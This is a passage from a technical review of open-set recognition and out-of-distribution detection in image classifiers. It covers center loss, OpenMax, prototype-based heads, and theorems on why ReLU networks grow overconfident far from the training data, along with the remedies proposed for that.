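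$$c_j \leftarrow c_j - \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\big(c_j-f(x_i)\big)}{1+n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of examples of class $j$ in the batch. If the centre is at 0 and the batch has three examples at 3, 4 and 5, the fraction is −12/4 = −3, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the centre moves to 1.5. A single example at 4 would move it only to 1. The rate $\alpha$ also limits how far a few mislabelled photographs can move a centre.

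Wen and colleagues trained the same network with three losses. One of these, the contrastive loss, pulls together the features of photographs of the same person and pushes apart the features of photographs of different people.

| Test | Softmax | Softmax and contrastive loss | Softmax and center loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, 6000 pairs of photographs | 97.37% | 99.10% | 99.28% |
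| YouTube Faces, 5000 pairs of videos | 91.1% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| MegaFace, finding the right person among a million distractors | 41.9% | 57.2% | 65.2% |
| MegaFace, matching pairs accepted at one false match per million | 41.3% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

The training set for the first two tests had 0.7 million photographs of 17,189 people. Google's FaceNet scored higher on the first test (99.63%) but was trained on 200 million photographs.

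Adding one term to the loss produced these large gains, with the data and architecture unchanged. This is good evidence that pulling features together makes distances more meaningful, even for people the network has never seen. The evidence about rejection is weaker, because the tests compare pairs of photographs by the angle between their feature vectors and never use the centres.

The centres also take up memory, adding 8.8 million numbers for 17,189 people with 512 features each. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) later avoided this extra storage in *A Comprehensive Study on Center Loss for Deep Face Recognition* by sharing parameters between the centres and the softmax head.

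### OpenMax

OpenMax adds class points to a trained network. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied it to AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1000 ImageNet classes. As features they used the activation vector, the 1000 class scores that enter the softmax. Each class has a typical pattern of scores. A photograph of a hammerhead, for example, gets high scores for hammerheads, other sharks and whales, but low scores for birds and baseballs.

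For each class, OpenMax averages the activation vectors of the correctly classified training images and measures each vector's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve gives $W_j(x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as an input moves beyond the usual range of class $j$. OpenMax fits a separate curve for each class because some classes are much more spread out than others.

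For a new input, OpenMax reduces the ten highest scores. If $v_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $W_{(i)}$ belongs to the same class, then

$$\hat v_{(i)} = v_{(i)}\left(1-\frac{10-i}{10}\,W_{(i)}(x)\right), \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(v_{(i)}-\hat v_{(i)}\big)$$

The total removed, $\hat v_0$, becomes the score of an added "unknown" class. A softmax over all 1001 scores follows, and the classifier rejects the input if "unknown" wins or if the top probability is below a threshold. (Bendale and Boult print $1-W$ where $W$ belongs, which would penalise inputs for being close to the class mean.)

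Suppose an image scores 12 for "hammerhead" and 5 for "great white shark", with $W = 0.8$ for the hammerhead, $W = 1$ for the great white and negligible reductions to the other classes' scores. The two scores fall to 3.4 and 1, "unknown" gets 12.6, and the classifier rejects the image. With $W = 0.01$ for the hammerhead, its score would fall only to 11.9, and "unknown" would get only 4.1.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that ImageNet had dropped since 2010, and 15,000 fooling images, which are artificial patterns optimised to get a high score for one class. OpenMax handled 3450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9847 more (12.3%) than the original network, which rejects nothing.

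Half of the unfamiliar images were fooling images, and OpenMax rejected those much more reliably than real photographs of unknown classes. A fooling image usually has one high score without the matching pattern in the other 999, so its activation vector is far from the class mean. A real photograph of a related object doesn't have this mismatch. OpenMax labelled a subway train as a streetcar with probability 0.64, higher than the 0.52 from softmax. It also rejected a mushroom from a known class that softmax had labelled correctly with probability 0.9991.

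Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax also fails to reject adversarial examples aimed at a closely related class, and they left adversarial images out of their experiments. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) calls OpenMax a first solution for open-set deep networks but lists adversarial images as a serious remaining problem.

OpenMax may not have needed the distances to class means. In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) dropped the means and modelled the activation vectors directly, still using Weibull distributions, and reported better results than OpenMax.

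### A distance score with and without a distance loss

OpenMax measures distances among features that nobody trained for that purpose. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, tested how much the training matters. Their score uses the $k$ nearest training examples instead of class points:

$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j=\hat y} e^{-\|f(x)-f(x_j)\|}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\|f(x)-f(x_j)\|}}$$

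Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, so $D(x)$ is the share of nearby weight that belongs to that class. They computed it on an ordinary network, one trained with an extra contrastive loss, and one trained with adversarial examples. They compared it with entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probabilities. The table gives AUROC values. The first task is to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the other tasks, the second dataset is the unfamiliar one. STL-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

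| Task | Score | Ordinary training | With distance loss | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on CIFAR-100 | Entropy | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| | Distance | 0.789 | 0.853 | 0.843 |
| STL-10 against house numbers | Entropy | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| | Distance | 0.798 | 0.870 | 0.901 |
| House numbers against STL-10 | Entropy | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| | Distance | 0.904 | 0.934 | 0.996 |

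On the ordinary network, the distance score did worse than entropy in every task. After training with the distance loss, it did better in every task, though only slightly in the last. Adversarial training, which has no distance term, often helped even more. Mandelbaum and Weinshall suggest this may be because it moves neighbouring points with different labels apart. Much of the improvement on unfamiliar images also appeared in the entropy score, which means that the features themselves had improved.

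$D(x)$ is 1 whenever all $k$ neighbours have the predicted label, whether they are one unit away or a hundred. Despite its name, the score therefore does not measure how far an input is from the data, a weakness it shares with a softmax over distances.

### Prototypical networks

Class means suit few-shot learning, in which a classifier must recognise new classes from a handful of examples each. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* trains the extractor directly for this, in many small tasks called episodes. Each episode picks a new random set of classes and splits a few examples of each into a support set and queries. The network computes the mean of each class's support features, scores the queries with a softmax over squared distances to those means, and adjusts the extractor to reduce the error.

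The network therefore stores no class points between episodes. The extractor also can't achieve a low loss by mapping every class to the same features, because with 20 classes that would leave the loss at log 20, about 3.0.

On miniImageNet, a set of small photographs, prototypical networks chose among five new classes with 49.4% accuracy after one example of each and 68.2% after five. Matching networks, an earlier method that compares angles between feature vectors, reached 43.4% and 51.1%. Prototypical networks worked much better with squared Euclidean distance than with angles, which makes sense because the mean of a class's examples is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. Every query belonged to one of the classes in its episode, so these experiments did not test rejection.

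### Convolutional prototype learning

In *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replaced the linear head with one or more prototypes $m_{kj}$ for each class $k$. The network assigns an input to the class of the nearest prototype. Gradient descent trains the prototypes and the feature extractor together, much as in the deep LVQ of Saralajew and colleagues.

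Yang and colleagues tried four classification losses, one of which is the generalized LVQ ratio with a margin added. Their main one is a cross-entropy over distances. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_j e^{-\gamma\|f(x)-m_{kj}\|^2}}{\sum_l\sum_j e^{-\gamma\|f(x)-m_{lj}\|^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the probability depends on distance, and the loss is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. To this they add the prototype loss

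$$\lambda\,\|f(x)-m_{yj}\|^2$$

where $m_{yj}$ is the nearest prototype of the correct class. This is center loss again, except that the points now also do the classifying.

| Dataset and network | Softmax | Cross-entropy over distances | With prototype loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.08% | 99.28% | 99.33% |
| CIFAR-10, plain convolutional network | 90.26% | 90.70% | 90.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.32% | 91.46% | 91.63% |
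| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.50% | 92.60% | 92.63% |
| Handwritten Chinese characters, 3755 classes | 97.55% | – | 97.58% |

The differences are tiny, and Yang and colleagues claim only that their network can match softmax or do slightly better. The results on Chinese characters are the most interesting because they show that learned prototypes can work with thousands of classes. In that experiment, the prototypes started at the means of the class features. On CIFAR-10, all ten started at zero. They still separate, because the cross-entropy loss moves each prototype towards the features of its own class and away from those of the others.

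Using more than one prototype per class did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 90.70% with one prototype and between 90.37% and 90.67% with two to five. Yang and colleagues think the feature extractor is powerful enough to gather each class into one cluster. *Open-Set RF Fingerprinting via Improved Prototype Learning* (2023), which applies the method to identifying radio transmitters, reports that the method usually learned only one effective prototype per class and suggests that the cross-entropy loss may be the cause.

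### Why rejection needs the prototype loss

Like the loss of the deep LVQ head, the cross-entropy over distances does not make a network place its examples near their prototypes. With one prototype per class, the gradient with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_f(-\log p_y) = 2\gamma\Big(\sum_k p_k m_k - m_y\Big)$$

The squared length of the feature vector cancels in the softmax, so the vector appears here only through the probabilities. With prototypes at −1 and +1, training pushes every example of the +1 class to the right, including examples already at or beyond +1. The push weakens as the probability of that class approaches 1 but never reverses.

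The prototype loss pulls each example back toward its class prototype. With $\gamma = 1$ and the prototypes held fixed, an example of the +1 class settles where $\lambda(f-1)$ equals twice the probability of the wrong class, which gives $f = 1.92$ for $\lambda = 0.001$, 1.50 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1.18 for $\lambda = 0.1$. Yang and colleagues saw the same trend in their plots of MNIST features, where the clusters became tighter as they raised $\lambda$ through these three values.

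The problem is worse when the network has features on which the prototypes do not differ. With a second feature and prototypes at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), an example at (1, 0) has squared distances of 4 and 0 from the prototypes, while one at (1, 50) has squared distances of 2504 and 2500. The difference is 4 in both cases, so both examples have a probability of 0.98 for the nearer prototype's class and the same cross-entropy. If training leaves known examples that far out, a distance threshold must either reject them or accept a very large region. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the prototype loss adds a penalty of 25 to the second example and nothing to the first.

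The added pull toward class prototypes, not the softmax over distances, makes a tight rejection threshold possible. But the pull applies only to known classes, so unfamiliar inputs can still be mapped to the same small regions.

### Digits against photographs

Yang and colleagues tested rejection with a network trained on MNIST, using photographs from CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar inputs. They varied the threshold and recorded the share of digits accepted and of photographs rejected. These rows have nearly equal acceptance rates:

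| Network and score | Digits accepted | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax head, top probability | 99.14% | 25.17% |
| Prototypes, top probability | 99.21% | 96.31% |
| Prototypes, distance | 99.20% | 99.99% |

Most of the improvement doesn't require a distance threshold. Using only the prototype network's top probability, which doesn't depend on absolute distance, catches 96% of the photographs, probably because many of them land between the tight clusters. Adding a distance threshold catches nearly all the rest.

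Yang and colleagues did not test rejection without the prototype loss, so the table does not show its effect separately from that of replacing the head. The argument for the prototype loss is based mainly on the gradients and feature plots, with some support from Mandelbaum and Weinshall's comparison. Telling digits from photographs is also an easy test.

They also used the mean features of one class of CIFAR-10 photographs as an eleventh prototype, without retraining. Accuracy over all eleven classes was between 99.20% and 99.24%, compared with 99.27% before. They added only one class at a time, so the result does not show whether the network could tell two new classes apart.

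### Three ways to set a class point

These methods move their class points by a gradient step, by a running update or by taking a fresh mean. Suppose a class point is at 0 and the current batch has examples of its class at 3, 4 and 5:

| Rule | Used in | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step on the average squared distance, learning rate 0.1 | Convolutional prototype learning (prototype loss only) | 0.8 |
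| Running update with $\alpha = 0.5$ | Center loss | 1.5 |
| Fresh mean | Prototypical networks | 4 |

A gradient step on the prototypes can improve both accuracy and compactness, because the classification loss moves them too. However, a prototype may drift away from the middle of its class, as in LVQ, because examples of other classes repel it. The classification loss also stops correcting a prototype once its examples have probabilities near 1, and then only the prototype loss pulls it back to the mean.

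With a running update, only examples of a class move its center, so the center stays near their mean. It lags behind while the feature extractor is changing, and the designer has to choose the update rate $\alpha$. The exact rate seems not to matter much, at least for faces, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy stayed largely stable over a wide range of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 1.

A class mean recomputed from the current features is up to date, but it is noisy when there are few examples and takes a lot of computation when there are many. OpenMax computes its means only once, after training. This saves computation, but the means cannot influence the features. *Learning Deep Convolutional Embeddings for Face Representation Using Joint Sample- and Set-based Supervision* (2017) describes a compromise that recomputes the means periodically. It also adds center loss only after a period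 of softmax training, because early features and means are not yet meaningful.

A loss that only pulls features toward their class prototypes can collapse all features and prototypes to a single point, whichever rule updates the prototypes. *P-ODN* (2019), an open-set method with learned prototypes, adds a cross-entropy loss over distances because training features and prototypes together with the pull term alone would be unstable.

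### What replaced these methods

Later researchers have changed most of the parts used in these experiments. By 2019, Wen and colleagues were describing a parallel line of work in face recognition that compares only the angles between feature vectors. In open-set recognition, some later methods fix the class points as anchors or learn "reciprocal points" that represent everything outside a class.

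Convolutional prototype learning itself lost its dependence on softmax. According to *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023), its inventors added a one-versus-all loss, which trains a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) builds on the resulting network and gives each prototype a learned distance threshold $\tau_k$. In essence, the probability of class $k$ becomes

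$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi(\|f(x)-m_k\|^2-\tau_k)}}$$

where $\xi$ is usually a constant. The classes no longer share a denominator, so the distance does not cancel. With $\xi = 1$ and $\tau_k = 4$, an input on the prototype gets 0.98 and an input nine units away gets less than $10^{-33}$, however far it is from the other classes.

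## Proofs about confidence far from the data, 2018 to 2023

Whether an unfamiliar input ends up far from every prototype depends on the feature extractor. From 2018, researchers proved theorems about how a classifier's confidence changes as the input itself moves ever farther from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of ordinary ReLU networks rises towards certainty, while that of RBF networks falls to the level of a uniform guess.

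### Why ReLU confidence rises with distance

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single weighted sum. The input space therefore splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the class scores are

$$s(x) = Vx + a$$

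where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ belong to that region. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling layers all keep this property.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $t$, so that $tx$ moves along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a ray that is inside a region at two points is also inside it everywhere between them. The ray can never leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, it must at some point enter one that it never leaves, and from there on the score of class $k$ is $t\,v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. If $m$ is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its softmax probability is

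$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne m} \exp\big(-t\,(v_m - v_k)\cdot x + a_k - a_m\big)}$$

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as $t$ grows, so $p_m$ tends to 1. With two classes whose scores differ by $0.1t$, $p_m$ is 0.73 at $t = 10$, 0.993 at $t = 50$ and 0.99995 at $t = 100$.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. When all the rows of $V$ differ, ties occur only in exceptional directions, so the theorem covers almost every direction. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output is constant anyway.

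Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax, doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data. With $T = 10$, the network still reaches the same confidence, but ten times farther out. A rejection threshold on the confidence doesn't help either, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1 along almost every ray. Using several networks may not solve the problem, because *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that other measures of uncertainty, including some that compare several ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values far from the data.

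A single measurement can drift far from the data while the rest stay normal, which is more realistic than scaling up the whole input. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to this case. Its model predicts a disease score from a brain scan and a time. If the scan stays the same, its contribution to the first layer is constant and can count as part of the bias. This leaves a ReLU network whose only input is time, so the original theorem applies. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, predictions already reach their limiting values at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed times.

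### A fixed radius for RBF networks

Hein and colleagues' other theorem is about an RBF network with one centre at each of the $N$ training inputs and a softmax on top:

$$s_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and let $\alpha = \max_{j,k}\sum_l |\alpha_{jl} - \alpha_{kl}|$ measure how much the weights of two classes can differ. The theorem states that if

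$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

then each of the $K$ class probabilities is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$.

The proof uses the fact that every kernel value is at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$. Any two class scores therefore differ by at most $\alpha e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and the condition on $r$ makes this at most $\log(1+K\epsilon)$. Each ratio $e^{s_j - s_k}$ in the softmax then lies between $1/(1+K\epsilon)$ and $1+K\epsilon$, so each probability lies between $\frac{1}{K(1+K\epsilon)}$ and $\frac{1+K\epsilon}{K}$ and is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$.

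For example, take $\gamma = 1$, ten classes, $\alpha = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Then $\log(1.1) = 0.0953$, the ratio is 104.9, its logarithm is 4.65, and the square root of that is 2.16. Once the nearest training input is about 2.2 away, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. The weights have little effect on this radius, since making $\alpha$ a hundred times larger only extends it to 3.0.

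Far from the data, the softmax probabilities approach uniform because the inputs are kernel values, which all go to zero, rather than squared distances, whose differences grow. This depends on the formula having no offsets. If each class had a constant offset, as in Broomhead and Lowe's network, the probabilities would approach the softmax of the offsets, which need not be uniform.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters much more than $\alpha$. With $\gamma = 1$, a network on raw pixels would not recognise a 20-pixel stroke shifted sideways by one pixel, because the shift produces a squared distance of 40. With $\gamma = 0.025$, the kernel is still 0.37 at that distance, but the theorem's squared radius grows to 186. A blank page is at a squared distance of only 20 from the stroke, well inside the region where the theorem guarantees nothing.

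### A radial head on ReLU features

Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to prove a similar result for a class of neural networks. For a radial head on top of a ReLU feature extractor, the ray argument gives part of the answer. Far enough along a ray, the features are $f(tx) = tVx + a$, where $V$ and $a$ now describe the extractor, and the kernel for class $k$ is

$$K_k(tx) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|tVx + a - c_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

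If $Vx$ is not zero, the squared distance grows like $t^2$ and the kernel goes to zero for every class, so a radial head rejects the input, whereas the same growth makes a linear head certain. If $Vx$ is zero, the features stop changing in that direction and the kernel stays constant, with a value of 1 if $a$ coincides with a class point.

When $V$ has at least one non-zero entry, the product of $V$ and a direction is zero only for exceptional directions. But $V$ can be zero throughout a region if all the units that produce the features are off there. For example, with a single feature $f = \max(0, x)$, a class point at 0.5 and $\sigma = 1$, every negative input has feature 0 and kernel value 0.88, whether it is −1 or −1,000,000.

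A more serious problem is that this limit gives no radius beyond which every input has a low kernel value. The earlier example had an extractor that passes on $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, with a class point at 1. The input (1, 1000) therefore has a kernel value of 1. Multiplying it by 4 gives a feature of 4, three units from the class point, and a kernel value of 0.01, so the kernel does fall along this ray. But (1, 1,000,000) is much farther away than (4, 4000), and its kernel value is 1 again, which it remains however large $x_2$ becomes.

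Getting a radius in input space requires an extractor that keeps distant inputs apart. If $\|f(x) - f(x')\| \ge L\|x - x'\|$ for some positive $L$ and all pairs of inputs, then an input at distance at least $r$ from every training example has features at least $Lr$ from those of every training example. No continuous extractor with fewer features than input dimensions can satisfy this everywhere, because it must map some different inputs to the same features, which is called feature collapse. A radial head therefore has a guarantee like the RBF theorem's only where the extractor avoids feature collapse.

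The closest published theorem is in *Natural Posterior Network* (2021), which replaces the class kernels with one probability density over the features. The evidence behind a prediction is the density at $f(x)$ times a constant, and when it is near zero the network falls back on a default answer chosen beforehand. By the theorem, if the rows of $V$ are independent in each region and the density has bounded derivatives, the evidence goes to zero along almost every ray. The theorem doesn't give a radius either. According to the paper, a network trained to recognise shapes will probably miss a change of colour if its features don't represent colour.

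The guarantee also had little visible effect on a realistic test. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the evidence score reached 77.8 out of 100, compared with 82.5 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. The ensemble had an advantage because it runs several networks per input.

Later papers have reused the theorem. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) applies it to predictions about how single cells respond to interventions. *Graph Posterior Network* (2021) extends it to the nodes of a graph, but only to nodes that receive nothing from their neighbours, because neighbours normally pass on some of their evidence.

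### Normalised distances in the limit

Many distance heads convert their distances into probabilities that sum to one. How these probabilities behave far from the data depends on the function applied to the distance. Suppose the features are at $tu$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $t$ grows.

A softmax over squared distances is equivalent to a linear head, so it tends to certainty. With plain distances, the difference $\|tu - c_j\| - \|tu - c_k\|$ tends to $u\cdot(c_k - c_j)$, which can't exceed the distance between the two class points. A softmax over plain distances, as in the IsoMax method of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore settles at a confidence below 1. A third choice is to skip the exponential and divide inverse powers of the distance by their total:

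$$p_k = \frac{\|f-c_k\|^{-n}}{\sum_j \|f-c_j\|^{-n}}$$

Far from the class points, the ratio between any two distances approaches 1, so the probability of each class tends to $1/K$. Harmonic loss, a later training method, uses this formula. The table gives the probability of the +1 class for a single feature with class points at −1 and +1.

| Feature $f$ | Softmax, squared distance (σ = 1) | Softmax, plain distance | Inverse square |
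|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

One dimension is a hard case for plain distances, because the feature can only move along the line through both class points. In two dimensions, with class points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), a feature at (1, 50) is 50.04 from the first and 50 from the second. A softmax over these plain distances gives the nearer class 0.51, whereas the squared distances still differ by 4. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most directions are close to perpendicular to the line between any two class points, so confidence based on plain distances may fall further than the table suggests.

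With two classes, the inverse square equals $(1 + r)/2$, where $r$ is the relative similarity from learning vector quantization, so it can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from distant ones either. Large powers also delay the approach to the limit. With $n = 20$, the probability is still 0.98 at $f = 10$ and only drops to 0.60 at $f = 100$.

### Bounded images and training on noise

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their ReLU theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and multiplying an image by a large enough number takes it outside that range. For images, a network only needs to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs within the range, and Hein and colleagues tried to train networks to do that.

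Their simpler method adds noise images to the training set and penalises confidence on them. They made half of these by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, then blurred them all. Networks trained in this way gave low confidence on such noise but were usually still very confident on noise that an attacker had adjusted. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore looks for the worst image near each noise image $z$ and reduces the confidence there:

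$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\ \max_k\, \log p_k(u)\right]$$

Each pixel can change by up to 0.3, and half of every batch is noise. These are the AUROC values for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with confidence as the score:

| Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary training | With noise images | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
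| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

The test error was 8.87% with ordinary training and 8.44% with ACET, so lowering the confidence did not reduce accuracy. An AUROC of 0.035 means the ordinary network was more confident about nearly all of the adjusted noise than about real photographs, and ACET fixed this. ACET also helped a great deal with house numbers, but it did not help with CIFAR-100 or the classrooms, which look more like the training photographs.

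To test the theorem, they multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. They also clipped the scaled images back to the allowed pixel range and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
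| Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Overconfident after clipping, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Every network reached 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts. ACET delayed this by a factor of about $10^{15}$ on MNIST but not at all on CIFAR-100. The clipped images matter more in practice, and the ordinary networks failed on almost all of them, so the problem also affects inputs that a camera could produce. ACET removed most of these failures, but half remained on SVHN.

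### Comparing two densities

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the classifier instead of relying on training alone. They fit one density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ to the known data and another, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, to a huge collection of miscellaneous images. If $q_k(x)$ is the probability that an ordinary network assigns to class $k$, and the two sources are equally likely, the new output is

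$$p_k(x) = \frac{q_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians. The guarantee requires every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than every Gaussian in $p_{\text{in}}$. Far from the data, $p_{\text{out}}$ then falls more slowly and becomes much larger than $p_{\text{in}}$, so the output tends to $1/K$ even if the network assigns a probability of 1 to one class.

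For example, suppose there is one measurement and ten classes, the network always gives one class 100%, and the densities are centred at zero, with a width of 1 for the known data and 2 for everything else. The new confidence is 0.70 at the centre, 0.38 two units away and 0.104 four units away. In a normalised RBF network, the widest unit also dominates far from the data, which ruins rejection there. Meinke and Hein made this effect useful by assigning the widest units to "unknown".

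Their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which the output is nearly uniform. It holds for any feature extractor because the Gaussians measure distances between inputs. They also derive an upper bound on the confidence throughout a ball around any input. They chose balls around noise images where no class could exceed $1.1/K$ with their method, then searched the same balls for images that fool other detectors. Every other detector failed on at least one dataset.

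Because the Gaussians don't use learned features, they also run into the problems with pixel distances again. They adapt the metric to the variation in the training images, but Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) concede in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that the Gaussians are too weak to guarantee anything about unfamiliar images close to the known ones.

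They replace the two densities with a second neural network that estimates the probability $\pi(x)$ that an input belongs to the known data. The output becomes $\pi(x)\,q_k(x) + (1-\pi(x))/K$. If $\pi$ stays below 0.1 across a set of inputs, a ten-class classifier can't be more than 19% confident on any of them. They compute such limits for small neighbourhoods by tracking the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Only the second network needs this analysis, so the classifier can have any architecture and keeps nearly all of its accuracy. An earlier certified method had to use shallow networks and reached only about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

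The second network's last layer is constrained to have only negative weights, to control $\pi$ far from the data. The ReLU units that feed this layer never output less than zero, so if any of them grows along a ray, the score used to compute $\pi$ falls without limit. If none of them grows, $\pi$ stays constant, which is feature collapse again, this time in the second network.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

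A network's weights are themselves uncertain, because the training data would fit many nearby values almost equally well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, average the prediction over a Gaussian distribution of weights with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. With two classes and uncertainty in the last layer only, the result is approximately

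$$p(x) \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mu\cdot f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, f(x)^\top\Sigma\, f(x)}}\right)$$

As the features grow, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to $t$, so their ratio approaches a constant and the confidence stays below 1. The class boundary doesn't move, so accuracy is unaffected.

A limit below 1 can still be very high. For a single weight with mean 1, the limit is 0.83 if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.9999999 if it is 0.1. A wider distribution lowers both the limit and the network's confidence on familiar inputs.

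A sequel, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), traced the overconfidence to the output's variance, which grows only as $t^2$ when the input is scaled by $t$. It added a random function whose variance grows as $t^3$. The ratio of the output's mean to its standard deviation then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and under the same kind of approximation the predicted probability of each class tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$.

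The extra variance had little effect near the data when applied to the raw input, so they also applied it to the hidden layers. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. With MNIST as the known data, the added variance reduced this share from 24.8% to 3.9%. With CIFAR-10 it fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%, and with CIFAR-100 from 69.5% to 65.8%. Using noise images to tune the variance lowered the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures to 24.2% and 63.0%. The guarantee about infinity is equally strong in all these cases, so it evidently doesn't determine the results on the harder tests.

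### An extra class that grows faster

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, keep a single network with a linear head and add one output for "unknown". A plain extra output trained on unfamiliar images isn't enough, because another class may still win far away. They therefore compute its score from the squares of the features:

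$$z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

Along a ray, the score for the extra "unknown" class grows like $t^2$, while the other scores grow at most like $t$. Far enough out, "unknown" therefore has the highest score in almost every direction, as long as the features grow. The extra class is trained on a separate set of unfamiliar images, which is meant to help with unknown inputs close to the training data.

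This is very close to the "rubbish" class of LeNet-5, whose competitive loss adds a constant $e^{-j}$ to the terms $e^{-\|f-w_k\|^2}$ in the denominator. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by $e^{\|f\|^2}$ leaves the probabilities unchanged and turns the known classes into a linear head with scores $2w_k\cdot f - \|w_k\|^2$. The score for "rubbish" becomes $\|f\|^2 - j$, which is the formula above with every $w_i = 1$ and $b = -j$. The later version learns the weights and is trained on examples of unknown inputs, which LeNet-5's formula did not require.

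Rashid and colleagues also point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input separately, keeps the class scores bounded, so a network that uses it can't become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Batch normalisation rescales features using statistics of the training data instead, so a remote input can still produce enormous scores. But even bounded scores can allow high confidence. If a two-class network can score one class 10 higher than the other, it can still be 99.995% sure about an input unlike anything in its training data.

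## Deterministic uncertainty quantification in 2020: kernel output and moving centroids

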